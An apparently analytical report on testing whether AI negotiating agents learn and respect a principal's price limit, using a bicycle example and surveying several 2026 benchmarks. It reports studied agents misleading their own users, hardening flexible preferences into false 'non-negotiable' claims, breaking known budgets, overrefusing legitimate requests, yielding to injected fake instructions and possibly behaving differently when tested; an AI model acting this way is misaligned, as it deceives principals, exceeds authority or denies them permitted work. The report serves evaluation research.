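The interval from the earlier bicycles, $54 to $66, helps keep the principal from overpaying. If the principal never haggles with colleagues, that is a lesson about manners, and the agent can still politely decline a colleague's price that is too high. Widening the interval for less familiar goods is sensible, but for a sofa it would soon be too wide to rule out any realistic price.

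Asking is the only one of these remedies that can reveal the principal's reasons. A question about scope, such as "Should I haggle with people you know?", is often more useful than a question about a single price, because the answer applies to many later deals and so can justify the interruption. The principal may describe how they would like to behave rather than how they actually do, but that may be the better guide to an agent's manners. For the colleague's bicycle, the agent should also ask whether the principal would pay $62 if the colleague won't go lower.

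## How a wrong limit shows in the agent's behavior

Suppose the agent starts bargaining for the bicycle. The principal's true limit is $60, but the agent might be using $54, the highest price the principal has paid, or $66, the price they walked away from. Or it might have the right limit but misjudge how much risk the principal will bear. The table gives a typical result of each error.

| The agent's error | What the agent does | What the principal notices |
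|---|---|---|
| Limit too high | Buys a bicycle for $64 | A purchase they regret |
| Limit too low | Refuses a final offer of $57 | A lost deal, if the agent reports it |
| Too much caution | Pays $57 when the seller would have taken $54 | Usually nothing |
| Too little caution | Insists on $54 until the seller leaves | A lost deal, if the agent reports it |

Overspending is the only error the principal is sure to notice, because it leaves a receipt. Early settlement is the hardest to notice, since sellers don't tell buyers how low they would have gone. Participants in Project Deal didn't notice that weaker agents got them worse deals. A designer who relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about overspending, and may keep lowering limits until the agent misses good deals that nobody complains about.

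Different errors can make a deal fall through, and the last few messages help to show why it did. If the seller made a final offer of $57 and the agent refused it, the agent's limit was probably too low. If the seller left while the agent was still making counteroffers, the agent may have taken too much risk. And if the seller wouldn't go below $70, the agent made no mistake.

High prices are harder to diagnose. A price above $60 suggests that the limit is too high, but a high limit can also make an agent give in sooner at prices below $60. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers' discounts shrank as their budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest average discounts. Some of this gap is automatic, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't pay full price. Still, an agent with a limit of $66 might pay $58 when it would otherwise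 have paid $55, and a $58 purchase wouldn't suggest that the limit was wrong.

### Why a wrong limit can stay hidden

When a seller makes a final offer, a wrong limit changes the agent's decision only if the price falls between the wrong limit and the right one. For example, agents with limits of $54, $60 and $66 would all buy at $45 and refuse at $75.

Suppose final prices are equally likely to be anywhere from $40 to $80. Only 15% of them fall between $54 and $60, so an agent with a $54 limit makes the right decision 85% of the time when the right limit is $60. After ten sellers, there is still a 20% chance (0.85¹⁰) that it has made the same decisions as an agent with the right limit. If every seller in town asks less than $50, the error won't show until prices rise.

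A good record is therefore weak evidence that the limit is right. Ten purchases at $45 show that the agent will pay $45, but the principal needs to know what it would do at $58 or $63.

### The same error in two markets

The cost of a wrong limit depends on what the agent uses it for. In the first market, sellers post final prices, again spread evenly from $40 to $80, and the agent buys if the price is at or below its limit, a. The principal's average surplus per encounter, counting encounters without a deal as zero, is

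(1/40) ∫ (60 − p) dp, integrating over prices p from 40 to a

In the second market, the two sides haggle. Sellers' minimum prices are spread evenly from $40 to $80, and the price falls halfway between the seller's minimum, m, and the agent's limit. There is no deal if the minimum is above the limit. The average surplus is

(1/40) ∫ (60 − (a + m)/2) dm, integrating over minimums m from 40 to a

| Agent's limit | Encounters that end in a deal (both markets) | Average surplus with posted prices | Average surplus with haggling |
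|---|---|---|---|
| $54 | 35% | $4.55 | $3.33 |
| $60 | 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| $66 | 65% | $4.55 | $0.33 |

With posted prices, the agent does best with the true limit. An error of $6 in either direction costs an average of 45 cents per encounter, because the agent makes the wrong decision in 15% of encounters and loses an average of $3 each time.

With haggling, the limit also affects the price. If the seller's minimum is $50, the three agents pay $52, $55 and $58. A limit of $54 instead of $60 saves $3 on every deal the agent still makes. The agent loses the deals with sellers whose minimum is between $54 and $60, but those would have brought an average surplus of only $1.50.

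With a limit of $66, the agent pays $3 more on deals it would have made anyway, and it makes new deals that are all worse for the principal than no deal. Three in ten encounters end in a purchase above $60, and these are almost half of the agent's purchases.

The understated limit now looks best. The most profitable limit to give this agent is about $53.33, so an agent that mistook the principal's earlier $54 for a limit would do almost as well as possible. A designer who tried all three limits and kept the one with the highest surplus would keep a wrong one, so the designer can't tell from payoff alone whether the agent's inference was right.

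The advantage comes from how the agent haggles, so an agent that knows the true limit can get it too. Suppose it bargains as if its limit were $54, but pays the seller's minimum, up to $60, if the talks are about to fail. Its average surplus would be about $3.78, as long as sellers don't learn to wait for the higher offer.

### Higher payouts and hardened preferences

Payoff and faithful representation also diverged in PRESENT, Pan and colleagues' October 2026 comparison of agents with and without a user. Eight models each played seven games 100 times with a user and 100 times without, for a total of 11,200 runs.

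In one condition, the agent had no user and was given the preferences in its prompt. In the other, it had to learn them from a simulated user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, who gave guidance before the talks, answered questions during them, and had to approve the final deal. The other side's agent had only written instructions in both conditions.

Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% in a simple game about the price of one item and 12% in a bicycle sale, but there was no clear gain in the two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most, at 19%. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which could be chance.

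To find out which part of the user's involvement mattered, Pan and colleagues also ran versions with a less active user. They counted how often the agent misled its own user, for example by misreporting an offer, claiming to have done something it hadn't, or inventing a reason to hurry.

| The user's part | Change in payout | Runs in which the agent misled its user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
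| Gives guidance at the start, then only stock replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Gives only stock replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |

The payout gain thus depended on what the user said, while much of the misleading behavior appeared even when the user said nothing useful.

In further runs with four of the models, Pan and colleagues found that a fully involved user raised payouts by 24.0%. The gain was about the same when the user no longer had to approve the deal (22.5%), when the user could read the whole negotiation (22.2%), and when the agent also had the preferences in its prompt (24.2%). A lack of information about preferences therefore doesn't explain why agents without a user earned less, since they already had the right numbers but bargained less well with them.

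Persistence may explain some of the difference. Agents with a user made 5.0 offers on average, compared with 2.9 for the others, and usually conceded in smaller steps. Agents that opened more aggressively also tended to earn more, with a typical correlation of 0.39.

Preference hardening, in which the agent presents a flexible preference as a fixed requirement, occurred in 2.9% of runs without a user and 17.4% of runs with one. In one run, the user asked the agent to push hard for a certain figure but not to treat it as a limit, and the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified these cases, and its labels closely matched those of a researcher who annotated 20 transcripts.

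Hardening barely correlated with payout (0.08), so it distorted users' preferences without reliably getting them better deals. The bicycle buyer's agent, for example, could tell a seller that $54 is the most the buyer can pay when $54 is only a target. The seller might believe this and leave, although $57 would have suited both sides. Someone who read only the agent's messages might also conclude that the agent had the wrong limit, when it had the right one and was bluffing.

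The agent's reports to its user can be misleading too. One agent pushed its user to accept a deal by claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, which the seller had never said. Agents misled their users in anywhere from 1.6% of runs, for GPT-5.6 Terra, to 50%, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the four models tested further, removing the approval step cut this share from 13.4% to 4.3%, probably because agents do much of their reporting when they ask for approval. Letting the user read the negotiation didn't reduce it. Agents also misled or wrongly pressured the other side more often when they had a user, in 5.5% of runs compared with 2.6% without one. None of this behavior was related to payout.

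All the users were simulated, but the results still give a reason for a principal to check the original messages when a deal falls through, and not just the agent's account of them.

### Agents that break a limit they know

If the agent buys a bicycle for $64, it may have wrongly inferred a limit of $66, or it may have had the correct limit of $60 and exceeded it. More evidence about the principal would help correct an inference error, but an execution error calls for a better model or for software that blocks the purchase. The designer can often tell which error occurred by checking what limit the agent had recorded when it bought the bicycle.

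Several experiments measure only execution, because the researchers gave the agents their limits or all the numbers needed to calculate them. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyers agreed to prices over budget in 0.4% to 11.8% of negotiations, depending on the model, averaged over five budget levels. All the violations came at budgets below the retail price, so a designer who tested only generous budgets would have missed them. Some of the lower budgets were too low for the seller to accept without a loss.

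*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found no consistent link between the size of a limit and how often models broke it. A low limit may therefore be less of a problem in itself than a limit close to or below what sellers will accept. Weaker models captured different shares of the surplus at different price levels, while o3, an older OpenAI model, captured 44–50% as a buyer at every level. So a weak agent could appear to have the wrong limit for cheap goods but not for expensive ones, even if both limits were right.

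Newer models keep to a stated budget much better than older ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had models negotiate for products from Amazon's catalog, including some for which no acceptable deal existed. GPT-5.4 never offered more than its budget when it reasoned at length, and did so in 0.8% of negotiations without reasoning. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, went over budget in 15.6%. Training with a heavy penalty for going over budget reduced the rate for a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 from 10.4% to 0.1%.

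Agents can also fail when they have to work out the limit themselves. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over supply contracts and told them to reject any that would lose them money. The buyer had to calculate its expected revenue from uncertain demand. With the weakest model from each of three companies, one side accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. In 79% of the losing contracts, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected revenue.

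| Model | Study | Negotiations in which an agent broke its limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Zhu and colleagues | 6.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Zhu and colleagues | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | Zhu and colleagues | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Liang and Xu | 36.2% |
| o3 | Zhu and colleagues | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Liu and colleagues | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | Liang and Xu | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | Liu and colleagues | 0% |

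All these models predate the current leading ones, and those with high rates are the oldest or smallest. The studies define violations differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable, but that alone can't explain the large gap between the two figures for GPT-4o mini. It rarely broke a budget stated as a single number, yet often accepted unprofitable contracts when it had to calculate the profit itself. An agent that reliably refuses to pay more than $60 for a bicycle might therefore overpay for a package with a lock and delivery if it has to add up the values itself.

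### Agents that concede too early

Keeping to the limit doesn't guarantee a good deal. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a limit and had each negotiate 1,800 times with a simulated counterparty that followed fixed rules. In the 600 negotiations where no acceptable deal existed, 12 of the models never agreed to a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so once. Where an acceptable deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o mini reached a deal at least 95% of the time.

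The prices differed much more. With failed negotiations counted as zero, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69% of the available surplus, Claude Opus 4.7 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64% and GPT-5.5 61%. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, captured 52%, although it had the highest deal rate, at 99.9%. If the bicycle seller's minimum were $50, the buyer would pay about $53.10 at 69% and $54.80 at 52%. These models are newer than those Zhu and colleagues tested, but later releases have superseded them too.

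An agent that bargains hard doesn't always respect its limit. The model GLM-5.1 held out for good prices but sometimes made offers past its limit when no deal was possible, though the other side didn't accept them. Doubao, another model, compromised quickly but kept to its limit. A principal who sees their agent give in easily at $57 therefore has little reason to think it would pay $63.

An agent can concede early because it treats its limit as a target. In one negotiation from Liu and colleagues, a Qwen3 model had a $56 budget to buy a beauty product listed at $70. Before training, it opened at $50 and offered its full $56 as soon as the seller asked for $60. After training, it opened at $10 and bought the product for $30.

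Too little caution also showed up during training, when the model at one stage had learned to open very low but not to persuade sellers, who kept walking away. The finished model did better, but it still reached fewer deals than GPT-5.4 when each bargained with a GPT-5.4 seller (75% against 91%). Its average score was more than twice as high, though, because its deals were so much better. An agent can therefore get a better average score while reaching fewer deals, a tradeoff that might suit one principal and not another.

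Other impasses result from errors in execution. Some of the older models that Zhu and colleagues tested as buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B with a low budget, kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated a minimum, until the negotiation reached its 30-round cap. These agents failed to recognize that the talks were over, which a principal might mistake for boldness.

Poor results can also come from knowing too little about the counterparty. Zhang and colleagues separated this from poor execution by telling agents the counterparty's limit, urgency and bargaining stance. Even with this information, 98% of the gap between GPT-4o mini's results and those of a near-ideal strategy remained. Claude Opus 4.7 closed its gap completely, so its main problem had been uncertainty about the counterparty.

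The final price may reveal little about what the agent knew. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running on Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model, that negotiated car purchases with ten terms. Each agent had exact weights for how much its side cared about each term. The agreed price depended strongly on the first price proposed, and only weakly on how much price mattered to the buyer or the seller. Agents also made poor use of what they knew about each other. When the seller knew the buyer's priorities, it often identified them correctly in its reasoning, but the buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse. If an agent buys a bicycle for $58, the price may therefore depend more on the seller having opened at $75 than on what the agent believed about its principal.

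### Agents that reveal the limit

An agent with the right limit can also lose money by disclosing it. Many of the weaker buyers Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budget early when the seller asked. Sellers then based their prices on that figure, even when it was above the list price, and the buyers accepted.

Li and Shi tested how well 13 models kept their principals' secrets from a counterparty who pressed for them. Nine of the models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, revealed a private fact in 12% of runs and a private limit in 2%. On scenarios written later, the rates rose to 18% and 9%. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-27B almost never revealed anything, but they failed to carry out legitimate requests, such as summarizing a principal's own notes for them, in 67% of runs. These models, too, are no longer the latest.

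Newer versions of a model don't always negotiate better. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's report that it trained Claude Opus 4.7 to withstand hostile agents, found that this training contributed to dishonesty, and dropped it for Opus 4.8. The newer model was more honest but "less able to negotiate good deals". A principal's results could therefore get worse after an update even if the agent's limit was right before and after it.

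An agent can reveal its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) lists several clues, including how quickly the agent replies, how large its concessions are, and how its offers level off. For example, if the bicycle buyer's agent offers $44, $52, $56 and then $58, each increase is half the previous one. A seller who continues the pattern will arrive at $60.

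The same leaked limit could cost the bicycle buyer several dollars with one seller and nothing with another. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that language-model counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know, so a good price doesn't prove that the agent kept the limit private.

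## Testing whether the agent has learned the right limit

A designer can't tell from an agent's deals whether it has learned the right limit, because an agent with the wrong limit sometimes earns more than one with the right limit. Designers can instead compare the agent's estimate with the principal's true limit. Since they can't look up a real person's limit, they can start with simulated principals, whose limits they choose themselves, and test with real people afterward.

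### Simulated principals with known limits

A simulated principal is a program that haggles using fixed numbers for its limit, its risk tolerance, and its estimate of how likely sellers are to come down. Kim and colleagues used simulated customers similarly, so that they knew the right answer to every problem.

One simulated principal might have a limit of $60, be risk neutral, and think a seller 55% likely to accept $54. It would refuse $57 and insist on $54, as the bicycle buyer did. The designer lets this principal haggle with a few simulated sellers, gives the agent only the records, and asks it to estimate the principal's limit. Repeating this with several hundred principals shows how large the agent's errors are and whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low.

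Even a perfect agent will make errors, because the records don't contain the exact limit. Suppose they show only that the limit is between $54 and $66, and every value in that range is equally likely. The best single guess is $60, which is wrong by $3 on average. An agent with an average error of $6 is misreading the evidence. An average error of $1 is also suspicious, and the designer should check whether the true limit got into the prompt by accident.

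Another check is to give the agent a different principal's records. If its estimate hardly changes, it is probably relying on something other than the records, such as the market price.

To test risk tolerance, the designer can tell the agent that a seller who asks $57 has a 60% chance of accepting $54. If the principal's limit is $60, the agent should hold out for $54 if the principal is risk neutral and pay $57 if the principal has square-root utility. Three negotiations are rarely enough to tell these two principals apart. Some simulated principals should therefore have longer records that include choices with stated odds, to test whether the agent can learn the difference when it has enough evidence.

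If the agent does badly, the designer needs to know why. Designers could borrow a method from TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. They told agents the truth about the counterparty, then repeated the negotiations with agents that had only the best possible estimate of it from the evidence.

A designer could do the same with facts about the principal. If limits and final offers are both spread evenly from $54 to $66, always making the right decision would bring an average surplus of $2.00 per offer. The other figures in this table are invented for illustration.

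| What the agent has | Average surplus per offer |
|---|---|
| The records | $0.90 |
| The records and the correct interval, $54–$66 | $1.40 |
| The true limit | $1.90 |
| The true limit, with no mistakes | $2.00 |

This agent loses 50 cents by misreading the records, 50 cents because the records are incomplete, and 10 cents by failing to act on a limit it knows. The designer could reduce the first loss with a better inference method and the second by having the agent ask the principal.

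Better estimates don't always lead to better decisions. In TERMS-Bench, the best possible estimate closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's results and those of a near-ideal strategy, and it made GPT-4o mini's results slightly worse.

### Finding the price at which the agent stops buying

The limit an agent reports may differ from the one it acts on. To find the limit it acts on, the designer can present final offers at every whole dollar from, for example, $50 to $70, repeat each offer 20 times, for a total of 420 offers, and plot how often the agent accepts at each price.

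The agent's effective limit is the price it accepts half the time, and the steeper the curve around that price, the more consistently the agent applies the limit. The table gives acceptance rates for three imaginary agents, calculated with the same formula used for the principal's walk-away.

| Final offer | Limit of $60, consistent | Limit of $66, consistent | Limit of $60, erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
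| $54 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 86% |
| $58 | 95% | nearly 100% | 65% |
| $60 | 50% | nearly 100% | 50% |
| $62 | 5% | nearly 100% | 35% |
| $66 | nearly 0% | 50% | 14% |
| $70 | nearly 0% | nearly 0% | 5% |

If the principal's limit is $60, the second agent has learned the wrong limit. The third has learned the right limit on average but would still buy at $66 about one time in seven. Software that blocks purchases above $60 would help the third agent, but better inference wouldn't.

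The seller has to make clear that each offer is final, since an agent may sensibly refuse $57 while bargaining is still possible. Each offer should also start a new conversation, so that the agent doesn't treat a run of rising prices as a negotiation. If the agent can consult its principal, the designer should also plot how often it asks at each price. An agent that knows only that the limit is between $54 and $66 should ask most often around $60.

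### How many probes are enough

An agent that usually refuses prices above the limit might still accept one occasionally. If it accepts 5% of them, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent probes is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so the designer needs 59 probes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. Rarer violations require many more probes.

| How often the agent breaks the limit | Probes needed for a 95% chance of seeing it happen |
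|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same calculation shows how little a clean result proves. If an agent passes 60 probes without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 5%, at 95% confidence. (A handy approximation for this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of probes.)

Only probes above the principal's limit count toward these totals, because an agent can't overspend by accepting an offer within the limit, such as a $45 bicycle. The probes must also be independent. If 60 probes consist of ten offers for each of six principals, a mistake about one principal's limit could affect all ten of those offers. In the worst case, the test is only as informative as six probes, and six clean results are compatible with a violation rate of up to 39%.

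*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, which presents each situation in seven versions. When calculating margins of error, the paper treats the seven versions as a group instead of as separate pieces of evidence.

If a designer finds a violation, changes the prompt and reruns the same 59 probes, a clean result may show only that the new prompt works on those probes. The designer needs new probes to find out whether the underlying problem is gone.

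### Changing tone and limit separately

A principal's tone shouldn't affect what the agent will pay. To test this, the designer can rewrite the principal's old messages to be warmer or blunter without changing any prices. The tone of the agent's messages should change, but its effective limit should stay the same. In the reverse test, the designer raises every bicycle price in the records by $10 and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. The effective limit should rise by about $10, and the tone should stay the same.

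The rewritten messages have to preserve what the originals reveal about price. A warmer greeting is fine, but if a calm refusal of $66 becomes an angry one, the agent has a reason to think the principal left because of the seller's manners, and it could reasonably infer a higher limit.

*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* found that personas can affect prices as well as tone. Its experiments included a control with no assigned personality. A designer could use the same kind of control to test whether each persona raises or lowers the agent's limit.

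A similar test should vary the seller's tone. To isolate the effect of language, four of SovereignNegotiation-Bench's seven versions keep the counterparty's concessions exactly as in the cooperative version and change only its words. Fake instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages had the largest effect, raising by 16 percentage points the share of negotiations in which agents failed a duty to their principal. Invented deadlines and invented legal limits had no clear effect.

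Agents can do worse when a counterparty's language reveals something useful. In TERMS-Bench, the language of some simulated counterparties gave honest clues to their bargaining stance, while that of others gave few. All 13 models captured less surplus from the counterparties that gave clues, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to agents giving too much away to friendly counterparties and reacting badly to pressure.

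### New goods, stakes and sellers

A test for overgeneralization needs both situations where a lesson should carry over and situations where it shouldn't. A principal's limit for an ordinary used bicycle should still apply if the next one is blue, but not if it is electric. An agent that widened its range for both bicycles would pass a test that included only the electric one.

The simulated principal supplies the right answer for each new situation. The designer might create one principal who is generous to colleagues and another who doesn't care about small sums. The lamp purchase fits both, so the agent should ask what to do about a colleague's $55 bicycle, and the test should give it credit for asking.

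An agent's results can change greatly with a new seller. Liu and colleagues also tested their trained buyer against an especially stubborn seller. The buyer closed 40% of deals, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, although GPT-5.4 had closed more with a more ordinary seller. A designer who tested only one kind of seller could therefore choose the wrong agent.

A designer should also test the agent against sellers played by different models, because its failure rate can depend on the model it faces. Li and Shi trained a small model to stay loyal to its principal and tested it on 108 combinations of scenario and prompt. It failed 33 of them when Claude Sonnet played the counterparty, 38 with GPT-5 and 49 with Gemini 3 Flash. It also failed about 10 percentage points more often on scenarios written after its training, so a designer should write some test situations only after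 the agent is finished.

Results from invented goods can still be informative. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test using price histories for 831 Amazon products and found that the ranking of 11 models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90). But the stronger models tended to do better and the weaker ones worse, so the gap between them was wider than it had been with invented prices.

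### Checking stated intervals

An agent can report a 90% interval, a range it gives a 90% chance of containing the principal's limit. The share of these intervals that contain the true limit is called their coverage, and it should be about 90% if the agent's confidence is justified.

With 200 simulated principals, a well-calibrated agent's 90% intervals should contain the true limit about 180 times, and usually between 172 and 188 times. Smaller tests can miss serious overconfidence. With 20 principals, an agent whose intervals contain the true limit only 75% of the time still has a 9% chance of covering at least 18 limits, the number expected from a well-calibrated agent. Arcanjo and colleagues' language model needed ranges about 16 times wider than the ones it gave, so overconfidence this serious is a realistic possibility.

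An agent could also get good coverage by giving uselessly wide intervals most of the time. The interval score, a standard statistical measure, discourages this. For a 90% interval, it is

score = width + 20 × (distance from the interval to the true limit, or 0 if the limit is inside)

Lower scores are better. An agent that predicts $54–$66 scores 12 if the limit is in that range. An agent that predicts $59–$61 scores 2 if the limit is in that range, but 62 if the limit is $64.

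Average coverage can hide poor coverage for some kinds of people. Suppose 80% of the simulated principals bargain calmly, and the agent's intervals always contain their limits. The other 20% sometimes storm out, and the intervals contain their limits half the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but the agent is badly overconfident about the people who sometimes storm out. The designer should therefore calculate coverage separately for different kinds of principal, and for new and familiar goods.

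### What existing benchmarks measure

Several benchmarks test negotiating agents, but most give the agent its own side's limit. They can show whether an agent respects that limit, keeps it secret or understands the other side, but not whether it would have worked out the limit from a few old negotiations.

TERMS-Bench comes closest in method because its agents report their beliefs. In each round, the agent estimates the counterparty's limit, urgency and stance. Zhang and colleagues compare these estimates with the true values and average the three errors into one score. That score ranged only from 0.21 to 0.27 across the 13 models, and models with lower error didn't reliably get better deals. Grok 4.20 had the lowest error but captured 60% of the available surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest error and captured 64%.

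The leading models' beliefs didn't become more accurate over ten rounds of bargaining, and some became less accurate. A designer could use the same format to ask the agent about the principal's limit after one, two, and then three demonstrations. If the agent is learning from the demonstrations, its answers should become more accurate.

SovereignNegotiation-Bench defines the principal's wishes more precisely. The agent receives one threshold for deals it may accept on its own and another that it must never cross, and it has to ask the principal before accepting anything in between. For the bicycle buyer, the thresholds might be $56 and $60. In 30% of situations, the principal tightens the limit during the talks. The scenarios include refunds, medical bills and private sales.

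Liu counts a negotiation as a success only if the agent gets a permitted deal when one exists, walks away when none does, and doesn't exceed its authority or reveal private information. The 17 models succeeded in 6% to 75% of negotiations, compared with 92% for a simple rule-based agent. Across all the models, the agent failed in at least one duty in 48% of completed deals. After the principal tightened the limit, 13% of deals met the old limit but not the new one.

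These models had publicly available weights and ran with little or no extended reasoning, so the leading models may do much better. The changing limit is still a useful test for any agent, because a real buyer might find a cheaper bicycle halfway through a negotiation.

PrincipalBench, from Li and Shi, also gives the agent the principal's private limits. Its 75 scenarios test whether the agent reveals secrets, gives in to pressure, hints that the principal is desperate, or refuses the principal's own reasonable requests. Nine of 13 models failed at most 19.5% of the time, and one failed 46% of the time. The three that refused too much failed between 54% and 75% of the time. An agent that refused to discuss anything would never leak the limit, so a test of secrecy should also include reasonable requests.

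Li and Shi used language models as judges. Three judges agreed on all 60 clear-cut cases from leading models, but two judges agreed barely more often than chance on the small model's more ambiguous responses. Testing a limit mostly avoids this problem because a program can check whether an agent accepted $62.

In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had language models sell bundles of Mercedes options to simulated buyers. The models were given facts such as the buyer's age and income band, but not how much the buyer would pay. Lei tested each method on the same 7,500 negotiations.

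| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 |
| Random offers | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Start high and concede gradually | 72.7% | $14,774 |

The models nearly always sold on their first offer, which suggests they asked too little. They ran without extended reasoning, but a 100-negotiation trial of DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning also produced quick deals and an average profit of only $5,232. Lei gave the models the cost of each bundle, so the benchmark tests how well an agent handles uncertainty about the buyer, not about its own principal.

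Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to measure what people value in a negotiation besides profit. They showed 180 participants pairs of negotiations between language models and asked which was better. They then fitted a score to the answers:

MERIT = 1.01 × CS + 0.88 × NP + 1.10 × AR

CS is the buyer's share of the available surplus, NP is how far the price fell from the seller's first offer toward the seller's cost, and AR is how closely the item matches what the buyer wanted. Each has a maximum of 1. The score predicted participants' choices better than profit did (0.80 versus 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

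Suppose the bicycle seller asks $70, has a cost of $50 and settles for $55. With the true limit of $60, CS is 5/10, NP is 15/20 and AR is 1, for a score of about 2.27. If the evaluator mistakenly uses a limit of $66, CS rises to 11/16 and the score to about 2.46. The evaluator therefore can't use MERIT to detect a wrong limit, because calculating the score correctly requires knowing the right one. Its weights also reflect a crowd's preferences, and a particular principal may care more about price or less about getting the exact model they wanted.

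| Benchmark | What the agent knows about its own side | What the benchmark mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| TERMS-Bench | Its exact limit | Inference about the counterparty |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Its exact limit and authority | Obedience and confidentiality |
| PrincipalBench | Private limits and instructions | Loyalty without excessive refusal |
| PrefBench | Its costs | Pricing for a buyer with a hidden limit |
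| MERIT | The most it would pay | Fit with a crowd's preferences |

In Project Swap, Anthropic compared agents' rankings of ten books with their principals' rankings. This is a closer test of what an agent learned about its own principal, but a ranking doesn't show how much the principal would pay for any of the books.

### Testing with real people

When the principal is a real person, the designer has to estimate the limit in some other way. One option is to show the principal a list of bicycle prices from $50 to $70 and ask at each price whether they would buy. The designer then picks one price at random and carries out the principal's choice, so the answers have real consequences. Someone who says yes up to $60 and no from $61 has a limit between those amounts. This method gives people the same reason to be honest as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, and many will find it easier than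 naming a maximum.

The designer should collect these answers separately from the agent's interview and keep them out of the agent's prompt so that it can't repeat them. Some participants should also answer twice, perhaps a week apart. If their limits move by $4 on average, an agent that is off by $4 may be about as accurate as anyone could expect. The test is expensive because the designer has to supply actual bicycles.

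An easier test is to hide one of the principal's past decisions and ask the agent to predict it. If the designer hides the walk-away from $66, the agent can infer from the other records only that the limit for a bicycle is at least $54, so it should say that it doesn't know whether the principal would pay $66. A confident prediction either way would be a bad sign, even if it were right.

Testing a method on hidden decisions from 200 people can show whether it works in general, although one hidden decision provides little evidence about a single agent. The designer should compare the method's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as accepting any price below the market average. Past decisions show only what people did, and de Melo and colleagues found that people may want an agent to behave differently from them. The designer should therefore also ask participants whether they would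 make the same choice again and whether they would want their agent to make it.

Blind review can help test the agent's limit. The principal sees two decisions for the same negotiation, one from their own agent and one from an agent whose limit is $6 higher or lower, without knowing which is which. If the agent has learned something useful, the principal should usually prefer its decision. A principal choosing at random would pick it in at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. The principal should also see the final offer and the alternative to buying, because otherwise they will prefer the lower price.

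Asking people whether they are satisfied is less informative. In Anthropic's Project Deal, participants who had both models negotiate for them preferred the stronger model's results by only 17 to 11. If the true share who prefer the stronger model is also about 61%, a study would need about 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

### Are simulated principals too tidy?

A simulated principal is given a limit and bargains by a formula, while real people change their minds, forget what they paid and walk out in anger. If the designer uses the same formula to create the principals and to infer their limits, a good result may show only that the software works as intended. Lei acknowledges a similar limitation in PrefBench, whose buyers' hidden preferences come from rules that the benchmark's designer wrote, and calls for checks against real buyers.

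This objection applies more to a pass than to a failure. An agent that can't learn the limit of a perfectly consistent buyer is unlikely to do better with a real person, but one that passes may still fail when its principal behaves less predictably.

Designers can make the test harder by including principals who break the agent's assumptions, such as by staging walk-outs, making offers they don't mean, or having limits that change from week to week. Suppose a fifth of the principals have a limit of $70 but always walk away from the first "final" offer of $66. An agent that takes each walk-away literally will exclude their true limits, so its coverage can't exceed 80%. The designer still has to guess how common such behavior is, which is one reason to test with real people as well.

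Simulating the principal with a language model instead of a formula would produce more natural messages, but the designer would know less about why the principal made each choice. The model might also be more agreeable than a real person. For example, Bose and colleagues' simulated user agreed with statements it had never made.

### Could the agent recognize the test?

A model that detects a test may behave more carefully than it would in a real negotiation. Twenty-one offers for the same bicycle, identical except for the price, are an obvious clue. The risk is greatest when testing whether the agent respects a known limit, because extra care could hide a fault. It is smaller when testing inference, because even a careful model cannot infer a $60 limit from records that show only a range of $54 to $66.

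The agent might learn the designer's habits instead of the principal's limit. If every simulated limit is a multiple of $5 or lies in the middle of the possible range, a model could guess well without understanding the principal. The rule-based agent in SovereignNegotiation-Bench shows how much knowing a test's design can help. Liu wrote it knowing how the benchmark generates scenarios, including which words appear in the titles of sensitive documents, and therefore treats its 92% success rate as an upper reference point.

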